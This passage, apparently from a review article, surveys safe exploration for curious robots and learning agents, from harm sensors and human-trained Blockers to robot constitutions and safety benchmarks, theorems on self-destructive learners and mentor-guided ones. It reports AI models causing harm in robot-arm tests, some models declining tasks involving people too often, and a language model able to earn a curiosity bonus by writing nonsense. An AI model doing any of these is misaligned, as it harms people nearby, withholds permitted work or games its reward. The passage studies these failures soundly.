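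Better starting knowledge can also help. If a reliable simulator shows that the long jump is safe, the designers can include it in the initial safe set. The robot would then have two areas to explore from, one on each side of the dangerous distances.

### The proofs and the networks that ran on the car

The strongest proofs use Gaussian processes, but the race car used neural networks. The computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so learning from 25,000 steps takes about 15,600 times as much computation as learning from 1,000. The car's learner also received 45 numbers at every step, which would make a Gaussian process harder to use.

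Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process (GP) with five neural networks and used the differences between the networks' predictions to measure uncertainty. They state that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems". The proof requires a model close to the true dynamics, and nothing ensures that any of the five networks is. As with curiosity rewards based on disagreement, networks that make the same mistake will agree and so look certain. When the networks are also used to decide what is safe, such a mistake may send the robot into a wall.

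Even the experiments with Gaussian processes departed from the theory. The main tests used only 30 models, enforced the limit with fixed penalties, and drew a fresh prediction at every step instead of following each sampled model through the whole episode. Vignola and colleagues compared this shortcut with a version closer to their proof, and neither broke the limit in the pendulum or cart task.

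In an experiment with a simulated cart, five neural networks were enough to keep the cart within its limit throughout learning. Adding more kept it further below the limit but slightly reduced its performance. The experiment does not show how many networks would be enough for a robot hand that handles unfamiliar objects.

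## How does a robot learn what counts as harm?

Every method for keeping a robot within a harm budget needs a way to measure harm. A robot can stay within its budget while causing damage that its designers did not specify and its sensors do not detect.

Suppose a household robot is free to explore a kitchen that contains a glass, a knife, a kettle and a child. Its designers have set a strict limit on contact force. The robot can stay within that limit and still nudge the glass off the counter, hold out the knife to the child blade first, and leave the hot kettle within the child's reach.

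*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of robot safety. Action safety, the only kind a force limit covers, means respecting physical limits. Decision safety means choosing actions that suit the situation, and human-centred safety means acting as people intend and expect.

### Sensors and artificial pain

The simplest harm signal is a reading of force, motor torque or temperature that passes a threshold. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work alongside people. Such limits don't depend on what the robot is trying to do, so they apply equally to a robot that follows instructions and one driven by curiosity. The impact penalty on the Shadow hand was a signal of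 this kind, and it made contact gentler.

Thresholds miss harm that happens away from the sensor. A robot's fingertip can register only a light push on a glass that then falls and breaks on the floor. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that follows a collision-free path and puts an electronic device into water. The signal can also come too late. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* points out that common driving simulators record no collision cost until the collision happens, so a car heading for a barrier gets no direct warning.

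An artificial pain reflex turns a sensor reading into a movement. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes a robot arm with a pressure-sensitive skin. A formula converts the pressure into a "pain gain", which determines how the arm withdraws. The reflex can adjust if the force keeps rising or there is a new contact. The arm then returns to where it was and continues its task. Detecting potentially damaging stimulation in this way is called artificial nociception, a term that doesn't imply the robot feels anything.

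This reflex could help if the child got caught against the arm, but it wouldn't help with the falling glass or the tip of a knife in the gripper. The study is about how an arm should withdraw from different pressures on different parts of its body, so it is not evidence that pain signals teach a robot to avoid harm. A curious robot that kept exploring after each reflex might repeat the same contact unless the pain was also penalized in training. At first the reflex might even attract the robot, as the iCub's protective layer may have done.

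### Learning from accidents and from people

A robot can also learn to estimate risk from past damage by training a *safety critic*, similar to the danger detector in *Recovery RL*. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a method called SORL that uses this estimate to steer a robot towards safer exploration and recovery. After the robot has broken enough glasses, the estimated risk should rise as soon as a glass comes near the edge of the counter, before any sensor registers a fall.

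To cover the kettle, the critic would also need examples of scalds, which nobody wants to supply. Jindal and colleagues argue against waiting for robots to have accidents, because the data would be scarce and the harm to people huge. They use accidents that people have already had, from a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from roughly 100 hospitals. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead predicts collision risk in a learned video model, so that a robot can train on imagined accidents. This helps only if the video model predicts accurately, and a model with little data on breaking glass might predict that the glass bounces.

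A person watching the robot can recognize harms that nobody thought to list. *Trial without Error* (2017) uses this knowledge as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action, and a person checks it before it happens.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and replaces the reward with a penalty.
3. A classifier called the Blocker trains on these decisions until it imitates the person well on examples held back from training.
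4. The person leaves, and the Blocker goes on checking every action.

*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) reports that learning from human intervention has trained agents without a single catastrophe. However, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) warns that a good Blocker can still need a lot of data.

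The Blocker is hard to test because catastrophes are rare. A robot that takes 20 actions a second proposes 72,000 an hour, far too many for a person to check one by one. If one in 10,000 is catastrophic, there are about seven catastrophic actions an hour, and a Blocker that never blocked anything would still agree with the person 99.99% of the time.

The Blocker also learns from the robot's past behaviour, so it becomes less reliable as that behaviour changes. *Trial without Error* suggests bringing the person back for further rounds of training. This may be manageable for a robot that settles into one task, but a curious robot keeps moving on to new things, so it might need the person indefinitely.

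### Does a vision-language model detect the danger?

A vision-language model learns from large numbers of images and texts, so it could in principle recognize that a hot kettle is dangerous without the robot having an accident or a supervisor teaching it. One method that needs little computation uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. The robot uses CLIP to compare its camera image with captions describing safety and captions describing danger, and the difference between the two results is its safety score.

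Researchers disagree about whether CLIP, a vision-language model, can warn a robot of danger before a collision. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) argues that it can, and shows one run in which the danger score for a simulated racing car rose several steps ahead. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* found no such rise in the same simulated task. The study also used CLIP to train simulated cars in traffic. The share of episodes with very high safety penalties fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. Some of the improvement may have come from cars driving less.

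Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, investigated what the score measures. They recorded racing cars whose policies never received the score, and found that it fell for about 20 steps before contact. The fall was large when obstacles were far away and unclear when they were close, which is evidence against the score anticipating collisions. Negating the safe captions made almost no difference, but captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. The score mainly tracked how closely the image resembled the scene that all the captions shared, a racing car on a track. A car that has veered off course no longer matches that scene, even if no obstacle is in view.

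In the kitchen, a score like this might fall when the robot looked under the sink and stay high when it held the knife near the child at a tidy counter. This prediction is inferred from driving, and CLIP is much simpler than the models that now control robots.

### Rules in plain language

Larger models can follow written rules. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Google DeepMind system that ran for seven months in four office buildings and collected 77,000 attempts at tasks. A robot drove up to some objects, one model described the scene, and a language model proposed tasks to do there.

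The language model's prompt contained a set of rules called a "robot constitution". Some adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and some described the limits of the robot's body. Others discouraged the robot from interacting with people or animals and from handling sharp objects, fragile objects or electrical equipment. The model then checked its own proposals against the rules. In the example kitchen, a robot that followed the rules would be safe because it would leave the glass, the knife and the child alone, and the kettle too if it was electric, but it would have little left to explore.

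Ahn and colleagues tested the rules in five scenes they had filled with things the robot should avoid, such as sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without rules or a check, only 18% of proposals were safe and feasible. With the rules, 70% were, and adding a check based on the same rules raised this to 83%. In a sample of 64 scenes from normal operation, the check caught only 17 of 31 unsuitable proposals. In the other 14 cases, a person was due to operate the robot remotely and rejected the proposal. Ahn and colleagues conclude that some human supervision is still necessary.

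Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated the rules automatically from hospital injury reports and from images that a model had altered to include hazards. They use "semantic safety" to mean the many common-sense limits that nobody can list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not pointing a knife at a person. They then used their ASIMOV benchmark to test how well a model judged whether particular instructions were undesirable. With the best set of generated rules, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or none.

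### Tests of physical common sense

Jindal and colleagues followed this with ASIMOV-2.0, which tests models on text, images and video. The leading models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging what an action would do, with a top score of 74%. On video, two of the three leading models scored 27 and 40 points lower than on text.

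The models also gave answers that violated a particular robot's physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often by misjudging what the gripper could hold. For example, a model might be told that the robot couldn't lift more than 20 kg, then asked to point to objects the robot could lift. After training on only 200 examples, one model had a lower violation rate than any of the others, so training can at least partly fix this weakness.

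Timing is another problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that Jindal and colleagues single out on this test, misjudged the last moment for preventing an injury by up to 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, a child's hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 75 cm, far enough to reach the kettle.

Newer models have improved. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when uncertain.

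Zhu and colleagues tested current models on 92 simulated robot-arm tasks and 13 tasks on a real arm. They counted potential harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counted even if nobody got hurt. They then added LEASH, a written safety policy with three checkpoints, where a fast model reviews the task, each action, and each operation that might be irreversible, such as opening the gripper or pouring.

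| Model | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.2% | 0% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Real arm | 23.1% | 0% | 84.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | Real arm | 76.9% | 38.5% | 53.8% |

Each real-arm figure is based on 13 runs, so even if none of them caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 21%. Some harm also came from clumsy movement, which good judgement alone would not prevent. For instance, Grok 4.7 hit the table and the robot's wrist camera.

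With LEASH, four models completed 11 of the 13 real tasks safely. They did not complete the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a hand and handing a small knife to a person. In simulation, two of these models rarely declined tasks involving people, so a simulated test can miss excessive caution as well as danger.

### Training the limits into the model

Another approach is to train safety into a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes SafeVLA, which deliberately provokes unsafe behaviour, gives it numerical scores and trains the model to do its task while keeping each score within a limit. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training usually treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot can give up some safety to do its task better.

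Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to avoid this trade-off with *ShieldVLA*, which pursues the task only where the robot can still stay safe and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores safety against written criteria, so people don't have to label every step. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced safety costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The result still depends on the scoring model, and a hazard it overlooks doesn't add to the measured safety cost.

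### Following instructions or choosing goals

Most of this evidence comes from robots that followed instructions or from models that answered questions:

| Work | Who chose the goal | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | A language model, within written rules | Unsuitable proposals, before and after checking |
| Sermanet and colleagues | The writers of the test | Agreement with people's judgements |
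| Jindal and colleagues | The writers of the test | Recognition of risks and physical limits |
| Tayal and Nambi | The designers of the benchmarks | Safety cost and task success |
| Zhu and colleagues | The person giving the instruction | Harm and safe success |

AutoRT comes closest to self-directed exploration on real robots. It favoured places with objects unlike those it had already seen, but then chose at random among the tasks that passed the check. About 95% of the attempts used a scripted movement for picking things up, which limited what could go wrong. *CAFE* (2026) describes a robot that sets its own tasks without specific instructions, but only within the categories of cleaning, safety and storage.

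Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, gave an AI system a more explicit form of curiosity. It writes programs for a robot and chooses what to practise by multiplying two scores:

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

Here r is the estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. For a single combination of object and skill, novelty is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier attempts. If the robot has lifted the glass eight times and succeeds 90% of the time, the score is 0.33 × 0.36 = 0.12. If it has never picked up the knife but succeeds half the time with that kind of grip, the score is 1, the maximum, regardless of how sharp the blade is.

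A separate check screened the programs for unsafe patterns. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured task success, which rose from 23.2% to 43.8% on one set of simulated tasks. They ran all the play in simulation and transferred only the finished skills to a real arm. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), the key difference between robots and software agents is the cost of carrying out open-ended proposals on a physical machine.

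Tests that use instructions can overstate the danger from a robot that chooses its own goals. In 29 of the 92 simulated tasks from Zhu and colleagues, the instruction was harmful, and a robot exploring alone would not receive it. However, the models did poorly on tasks where the goal was harmless but the obvious way to achieve it was not, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. Robots that choose their own goals face this problem too.

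The tests can also understate the danger, because curiosity changes which tasks a robot chooses. After AutoRT's check, 14 of the remaining 214 proposals were unsuitable, so a random choice would pick one about 7% of the time. If those 14 were also the more unusual proposals, and a curious robot was three times as likely to choose each of them as each suitable one, it would pick an unsuitable task about 17% of the time (42/242), even though the check was no worse. None of these studies measured this effect.

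### Prior knowledge in unfamiliar situations

The main argument for prior knowledge is that some lessons are too dangerous to learn by trial and error. A robot that already has information about knives can avoid handing one to a child blade first without having cut anyone. AutoRT's results support this, since the written rules greatly improved its proposals before the robot had touched anything.

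The main argument against relying on prior knowledge is that, like a learned danger detector, it is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that curiosity favours. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialized physical work. The gripper errors that Jindal and colleagues found are an example, because general knowledge about glasses does not include how a particular gripper holds one. Prior knowledge can also make a robot too cautious. If a model blocks every task that involves a knife near a person, the robot never learns to hand over a knife safely.

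Neither argument rules out using prior knowledge alongside sensors and supervision. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If two layers each miss one hazard in ten and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But they could still miss one in ten if both fail on the same unfamiliar objects.

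Layers that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same hazard. If the kettle looked like a vase, a written rule about kettles and a vision-language model might both miss it, but a temperature sensor in the gripper would register the heat as soon as the robot picked it up. The sensor would not stop the robot from offering the kettle to the child unless somebody had also written a rule about hot objects.

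## Must a learner that tries everything eventually destroy itself?

The methods described so far limit harm by keeping a robot from trying certain things. This conflicts with a goal that theorists have set for learners, that of eventually acting as well as possible in any surroundings. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a learner guaranteed to reach this goal must keep trying everything. Under one assumption about its surroundings, such a learner will either destroy itself or become incapable of destroying itself.

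Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that a learner following a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. The learner can therefore recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments that change over time and never reset.

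### What the guarantee requires

Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy at a given moment is a weighted average of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting less. Write V for the value of the learner's own policy and V* for the best value that any policy could achieve from the same position. A learner has *strong asymptotic optimality* if

V* − V → 0 with probability 1, in every computable environment

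*Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and another gives the same reward with probability 1/3. The strong version requires the chance of pressing the worse button to shrink to zero, while the weak version lets the learner keep returning to it, for example at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, as long as its share of all presses shrinks to zero.

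Both definitions compare policies from wherever the learner is now. If a robot has fallen into a pit where every action earns nothing, V and V* are both zero, so the robot counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider this a much weaker requirement than the usual one, which concerns *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with following the best policy from the beginning. Theorists already knew that learners designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues show that even the weaker requirement leads to destruction.

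### Why the learner can never stop testing

The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, which is that no course of action in the real environment can keep rewards close to the maximum forever. The assumption still allows frequent maximum rewards, since a robot that earned 1 on every other step and 0 on the rest would have a value of only about 0.5.

Suppose a robot arm works next to a running fan and can put its hand in. The argument then goes as follows:

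1. Assume that the arm reaches into the fan n times and never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly until reach n + 1 and gives the maximum reward forever after that. A program could simulate this world, so the guarantee has to hold there too.
3. The arm never makes reach n + 1, so it observes the same things in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
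4. In the second world, the arm could get a value of 1 by reaching into the fan once more. Its actual value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven Assumption, so the gap never closes.
5. The arm therefore fails to become optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee. It can't stop after n reaches, whatever n is.

The second world is absurd, but the guarantee covers every computable environment, however improbable. A million bad experiences with the fan don't rule out a world where the next reach has a different result. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to behaviours of any length by adding one action at a time, and call the result the Try Everything Lemma.

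Now suppose that each test has a probability of at least ε of destroying the arm. The chance of surviving n separate tests is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, the arm has a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 tests. Because the tests never stop, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

Even if the arm learns to reach past the fan safely, it still has to keep trying the clumsiest way of reaching, because the lemma applies to every policy a program could carry out.

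The proof works for any event, so it doesn't need a definition of destruction. It applies equally to breaking a glass or injuring a person, but it doesn't determine which happens first. The order matters because an arm that has destroyed itself can no longer injure anyone. For learners with only the weak guarantee, the theorem is slightly weaker because it requires the dangerous opportunity to take up a lasting share of the learner's time. A learner judged on its average performance can neglect opportunities that become ever rarer and still meet the guarantee.

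### The other outcome

Under the theorem, the learner avoids destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed policy would have a probability of at least ε of causing the event within a set number of steps.

Cohen and colleagues call a learner in this position incapacitated. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm, so anyone with no means of self-harm would have lost many other abilities too. Similarly, an arm with a seized elbow may be unable to reach the fan, but it also can't do much else.

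The theorem proves only that the event is out of reach, and "incapacitated" is an interpretation of that result. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. Caging the fan would remove one way for the arm to destroy itself and hardly any of its useful ability. A safety filter that the learner can't override would have a similar effect, because in the theorem, anything outside the learner counts as part of its environment. Preventing every way a robot could destroy itself would restrict it much more than caging one fan.

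### A learner that decides to stop

A learner can avoid destroying itself by accepting that it may miss the best policy. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each way the world could be and chooses the policy with the highest expected value.

Their example can be pictured as two levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The learner starts with a probability of ½ that the second lever never gives a reward and ¼ that it gives 1 from the start, with the remaining ¼ spread over all later starting times. It multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9 for each step into the future.

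If the learner only ever pulls the first lever, its value is 0.5. If it tries the second lever once at the start, and goes back to the first if that fails, its value is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The factor of 0.9 is there because a failed test costs one step's reward. Since 0.5875 is more than 0.5, the learner should explore.

Suppose the learner later tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The lever can't have started paying by then, and the probability that it never will rises to 102/103. Even if the learner got a value of 1 in every other case, the value of another test would be at most

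(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the learner should never touch the second lever again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already have been enough.

If the lever starts giving reward at step 1,000, the learner will never find out and will get half the reward it could have had. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, but its choice isn't foolish, because it weighed a small chance of a better reward against what it would lose by looking for it. One author recalls wondering as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough would fly, and being bothered that there was no safe way to find out.

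A learner that eventually stops exploring may still try something fatal first, and what it tries depends on the probabilities it started with. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that these probabilities can lead AIXI, an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every computable environment, either to avoid traps or to fall into them.

### What the theorem leaves open

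The theorem applies to the three best-known asymptotically optimal learners, and Cohen and colleagues report that it holds for them even without the No Heaven Assumption. One of them, Inq, comes from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) and explores more when it expects to learn more. Robots that receive information gain as an intrinsic reward are based on a similar idea.

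None of the robots described earlier had a guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't predict what will happen to them. They may stop exploring because their intrinsic reward fades, because their networks generalize from past failures, or because somebody switches them off. Designers can also rule out some environments in advance. If they can justifiably assume that similar actions always have similar results, the learner no longer has to prepare for the second world in the proof. The methods that start from a known safe policy rely on such assumptions.

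The theorem also does not predict how long the arm will last. If the arm takes every opportunity to reach into the fan, with a 1% chance of destruction each time, it has a 50% chance of destroying itself within 69 opportunities. If it instead takes the nth opportunity with probability 1/n, it will still never stop testing, but it would need about 7 × 10²⁹ opportunities to reach a 50% chance of destruction. At one opportunity per second, that is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. The theorem applies equally to both arms, although an engineer would find the second acceptable.

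The result is therefore best read as an objection to the goal of building a learner that is certain to find the best policy everywhere, because such a learner can't leave anything untried.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their learner, Mentee, never explores on its own. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The mentor could be a person or a system that people already trust.

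Mentee keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about how the mentor behaves. From these it estimates Gₘ, the information it would expect to gain from watching the mentor act for m steps. Slightly simplified, the probability that it defers is

weighted average over every length m of min(1, η · Gₘ / m)

Here η sets how readily Mentee defers, and shorter lengths have more weight. With η = 0.1, Mentee would defer 20% of the time for an expected gain of 2 bits per step, and 1% of the time for 0.1 bits.

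Cohen and colleagues prove two things about Mentee, provided that its starting beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that it doesn't look ever further ahead as time goes on:

- The probability of deferring goes to zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain.
- In the long run, the value of Mentee's policy is at least as high as the value of the mentor's. Once Mentee can predict what following the mentor would bring, it will choose something else only if that looks at least as good.

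Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 75% of the time, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than the three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

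The comparison with the mentor is more informative than the comparison with the other three learners, because it shows that a learner can surpass a safe but unskilled mentor. The other three had nobody to tell them where the traps were, so their worse results mostly show that this information was valuable.

Mentee has no overall safety guarantee. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it may still destroy itself when it isn't exploring, by taking an action it wrongly predicts will go well. The second result doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position. After a fatal mistake, the mentor would do no better from that position.

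### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) sets the stricter goal of low regret from the beginning. It starts with an environment that has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to a trap that gives 0 forever. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An algorithm cannot determine which environment it is in without acting, so every algorithm fails in at least one of them unless it gets outside help.

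Kosoy's learner can delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and drops those that become too improbable. It acts for itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might have taken the same action. Because the advisor never enters traps, any such action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list.

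With this help, the learner can approach the best possible performance even if the advisor rarely chooses well. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. However, the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to a chosen planning horizon.

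A robot with a camera is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge which situations are similar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when judging similarity is enough to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. They assume that an action a mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

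They first prove that this isn't enough in general. If the learner asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, its chance of catastrophe can approach 100% in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so help in one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests for help. The learner never asks for help in at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess in those. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, and if each has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000.

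The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods if there were no danger. The learner mostly takes the action it thinks the mentor would take, but it asks for help if the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. As the planned run gets longer, both the share of steps on which the learner asks for help and its total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

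Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They criticize asymptotic optimality for counting a learner as successful once it is trapped in "Hell", a state where every action is equally bad. They instead compare the learner with the mentor, run separately from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches a good state and the learner a trap, the difference is added to the learner's loss on every later step. By this measure, their learner's average loss and its rate of asking for help both go to zero, with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

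The rate falls very slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. Over T steps, the number of requests grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the count of those numbers. If constant factors are left out, a million steps would need about 32,000 requests when n is 1. For a seven-jointed arm, n is 14 and the figure is about 630,000. The learner also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built one.

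### If the mentor doesn't recognize a danger

A mentor can avoid a danger without recognizing it. Someone who always carries a kettle by the handle may never have considered what would happen if a robot gripped it by the lid. This ignorance does little harm to learners that copy the mentor or ask what to do, because they need only an example of a safe action. But a supervisor who had to veto the robot's dangerous proposals would fail to stop the ones they didn't recognize. Cohen and colleagues think a veto is better if the mentor can recognize risky actions, because it interferes less with the learner. They expect, however, that in complex environments people will often avoid dangerous sequences of actions without being able to recognize them.

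The guarantees offer little protection if the mentor itself takes a fatal action. Kosoy's proof no longer applies, and the learner may class the action as safe because the mentor took it. The results from 2024 and 2025 still hold, but they guarantee only that the learner will be nearly as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe on each step has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without one, and a learner that matched it would do no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

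Pessimistic learners deal with part of this problem. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized learner that avoids causing unprecedented events, with a probability as high as the designer likes, even though nobody has told it which events are bad. In a simpler version by Ebtekar and Cohen, real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner also considers a terrible reward of −L possible. When something happens for the first time, the learner can't rule out that −L will follow, so its expected value drops. If that value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

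They prove that, if L is large enough, this learner will never cause an event that a short program can describe unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times as large. The same limit applies to good events, so the learner can't be the first to make a discovery that a short program can describe. An exact version of the learner is impossible to compute. The protection also depends on the mentors, who may have to take over in a situation that the learner's earlier actions have already made dangerous.

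A robot may also have no mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which is always safe and earns nothing. The policy works well in familiar situations, but its losses elsewhere can be arbitrarily large. A learner that always acts on its first step, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss. Their cautious algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and its average loss goes to zero if the situations keep coming from the same fixed distribution. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, so it must keep abstaining.

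## How far do the robot findings apply to more general self-directed learners?

A general self-directed learner chooses its own goals or its own data across many settings. It could be a household robot, a program that runs its own experiments, or a language model that writes its own practice problems. Researchers have studied curiosity mostly in small simulated agents and a few robots, so applying their findings to these learners is an argument by analogy. A finding should carry over only where its cause is also present:

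| Finding | Cause | What would have to be true elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to noise | The reward counts errors that practice can't remove | The learner earns reward for surprise and can reach or create endless randomness |
| Lasting interest in rare states | The reward stays high where data are scarce | The learner earns reward for novelty, and dangerous states stay rare in its data |
| Permanent loss from one mistake | The surroundings don't return to how they were | The learner can do things nobody can undo, without knowing beforehand which they are |
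| Hard impacts and wear | A body of limited strength | The learner controls machinery |

Most current software agents don't meet the first two conditions. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents built on language models explore at random and are not curious in the sense used for robots. In the paper's example, a typical agent studying a new material comes up with many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and records the failures. A curious agent would predict the result of each experiment under competing hypotheses and run the experiment that best told them apart.

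They found only a few systems of the second kind. One, WorldLLM, keeps written hypotheses about how its environment responds and chooses actions by intrinsic reward alone. Prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. Designers may have a practical reason to choose the reward most vulnerable to noise.

### A language model can make its own noise

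Curiosity does appear in the training of some language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model on maths problems and added a bonus for answers that were improbable by the model's own estimate:

B = −(1/T) · sum of log p(token)

Tokens are words or pieces of words, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the model gave to each one. If the model gives every token of an ordinary answer a probability of ½, the bonus is 0.69. If it picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bonus is 11.5, more than 16 times as much. This is the noisy-TV problem, except that the model can produce endless randomness itself by writing nonsense.

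Dai and colleagues prevented this by limiting the bonus:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B)

Here r is the reward for the answer itself, κ sets the cap on the bonus, α scales the bonus and ω shrinks during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 2 and ω is 1. The bonus is then at most 0.5, so a nonsensical wrong answer earns at most −0.5, while any right answer earns at least 1.

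The model's average score on four sets of maths problems was 48.2 without the curiosity bonus and 50.6 when the bonus started strong and then dropped abruptly. When the bonus never shrank, the score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. The bonus was capped in all these runs, so they don't show what an uncapped bonus would do.

Other researchers take similar precautions. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits its reward for varied answers and gives it only for correct ones. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) applied random network distillation to language models and found that scoring novelty after every token severely degraded performance, so it scores each response as a whole. Overlap between states, rather than noise, may have caused the problem, since scoring every token treats a 1,000-token response as 1,000 overlapping states.

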